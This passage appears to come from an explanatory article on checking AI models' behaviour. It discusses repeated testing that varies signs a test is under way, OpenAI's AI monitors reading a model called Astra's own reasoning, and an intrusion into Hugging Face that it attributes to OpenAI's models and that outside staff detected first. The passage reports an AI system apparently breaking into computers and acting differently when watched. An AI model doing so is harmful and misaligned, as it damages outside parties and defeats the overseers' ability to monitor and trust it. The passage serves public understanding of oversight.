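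A model is easier to study than a person in one respect. Researchers can restore a model to the same starting point, which they cannot do with a patient who has already visited the clinic. They can then repeat a test thousands of times, changing only one sign that a test is under way.

An independent check is harder to find. When the gear lever on Ihde's boat failed, he could see that the boat was still moving. OpenAI watches Astra in ordinary use, but its monitors are also AI systems, and some of what they read is reasoning that Astra wrote. Customers' reports and records from the affected computers offer evidence that comes from neither Astra nor the monitors. Hugging Face's security staff, for example, detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.
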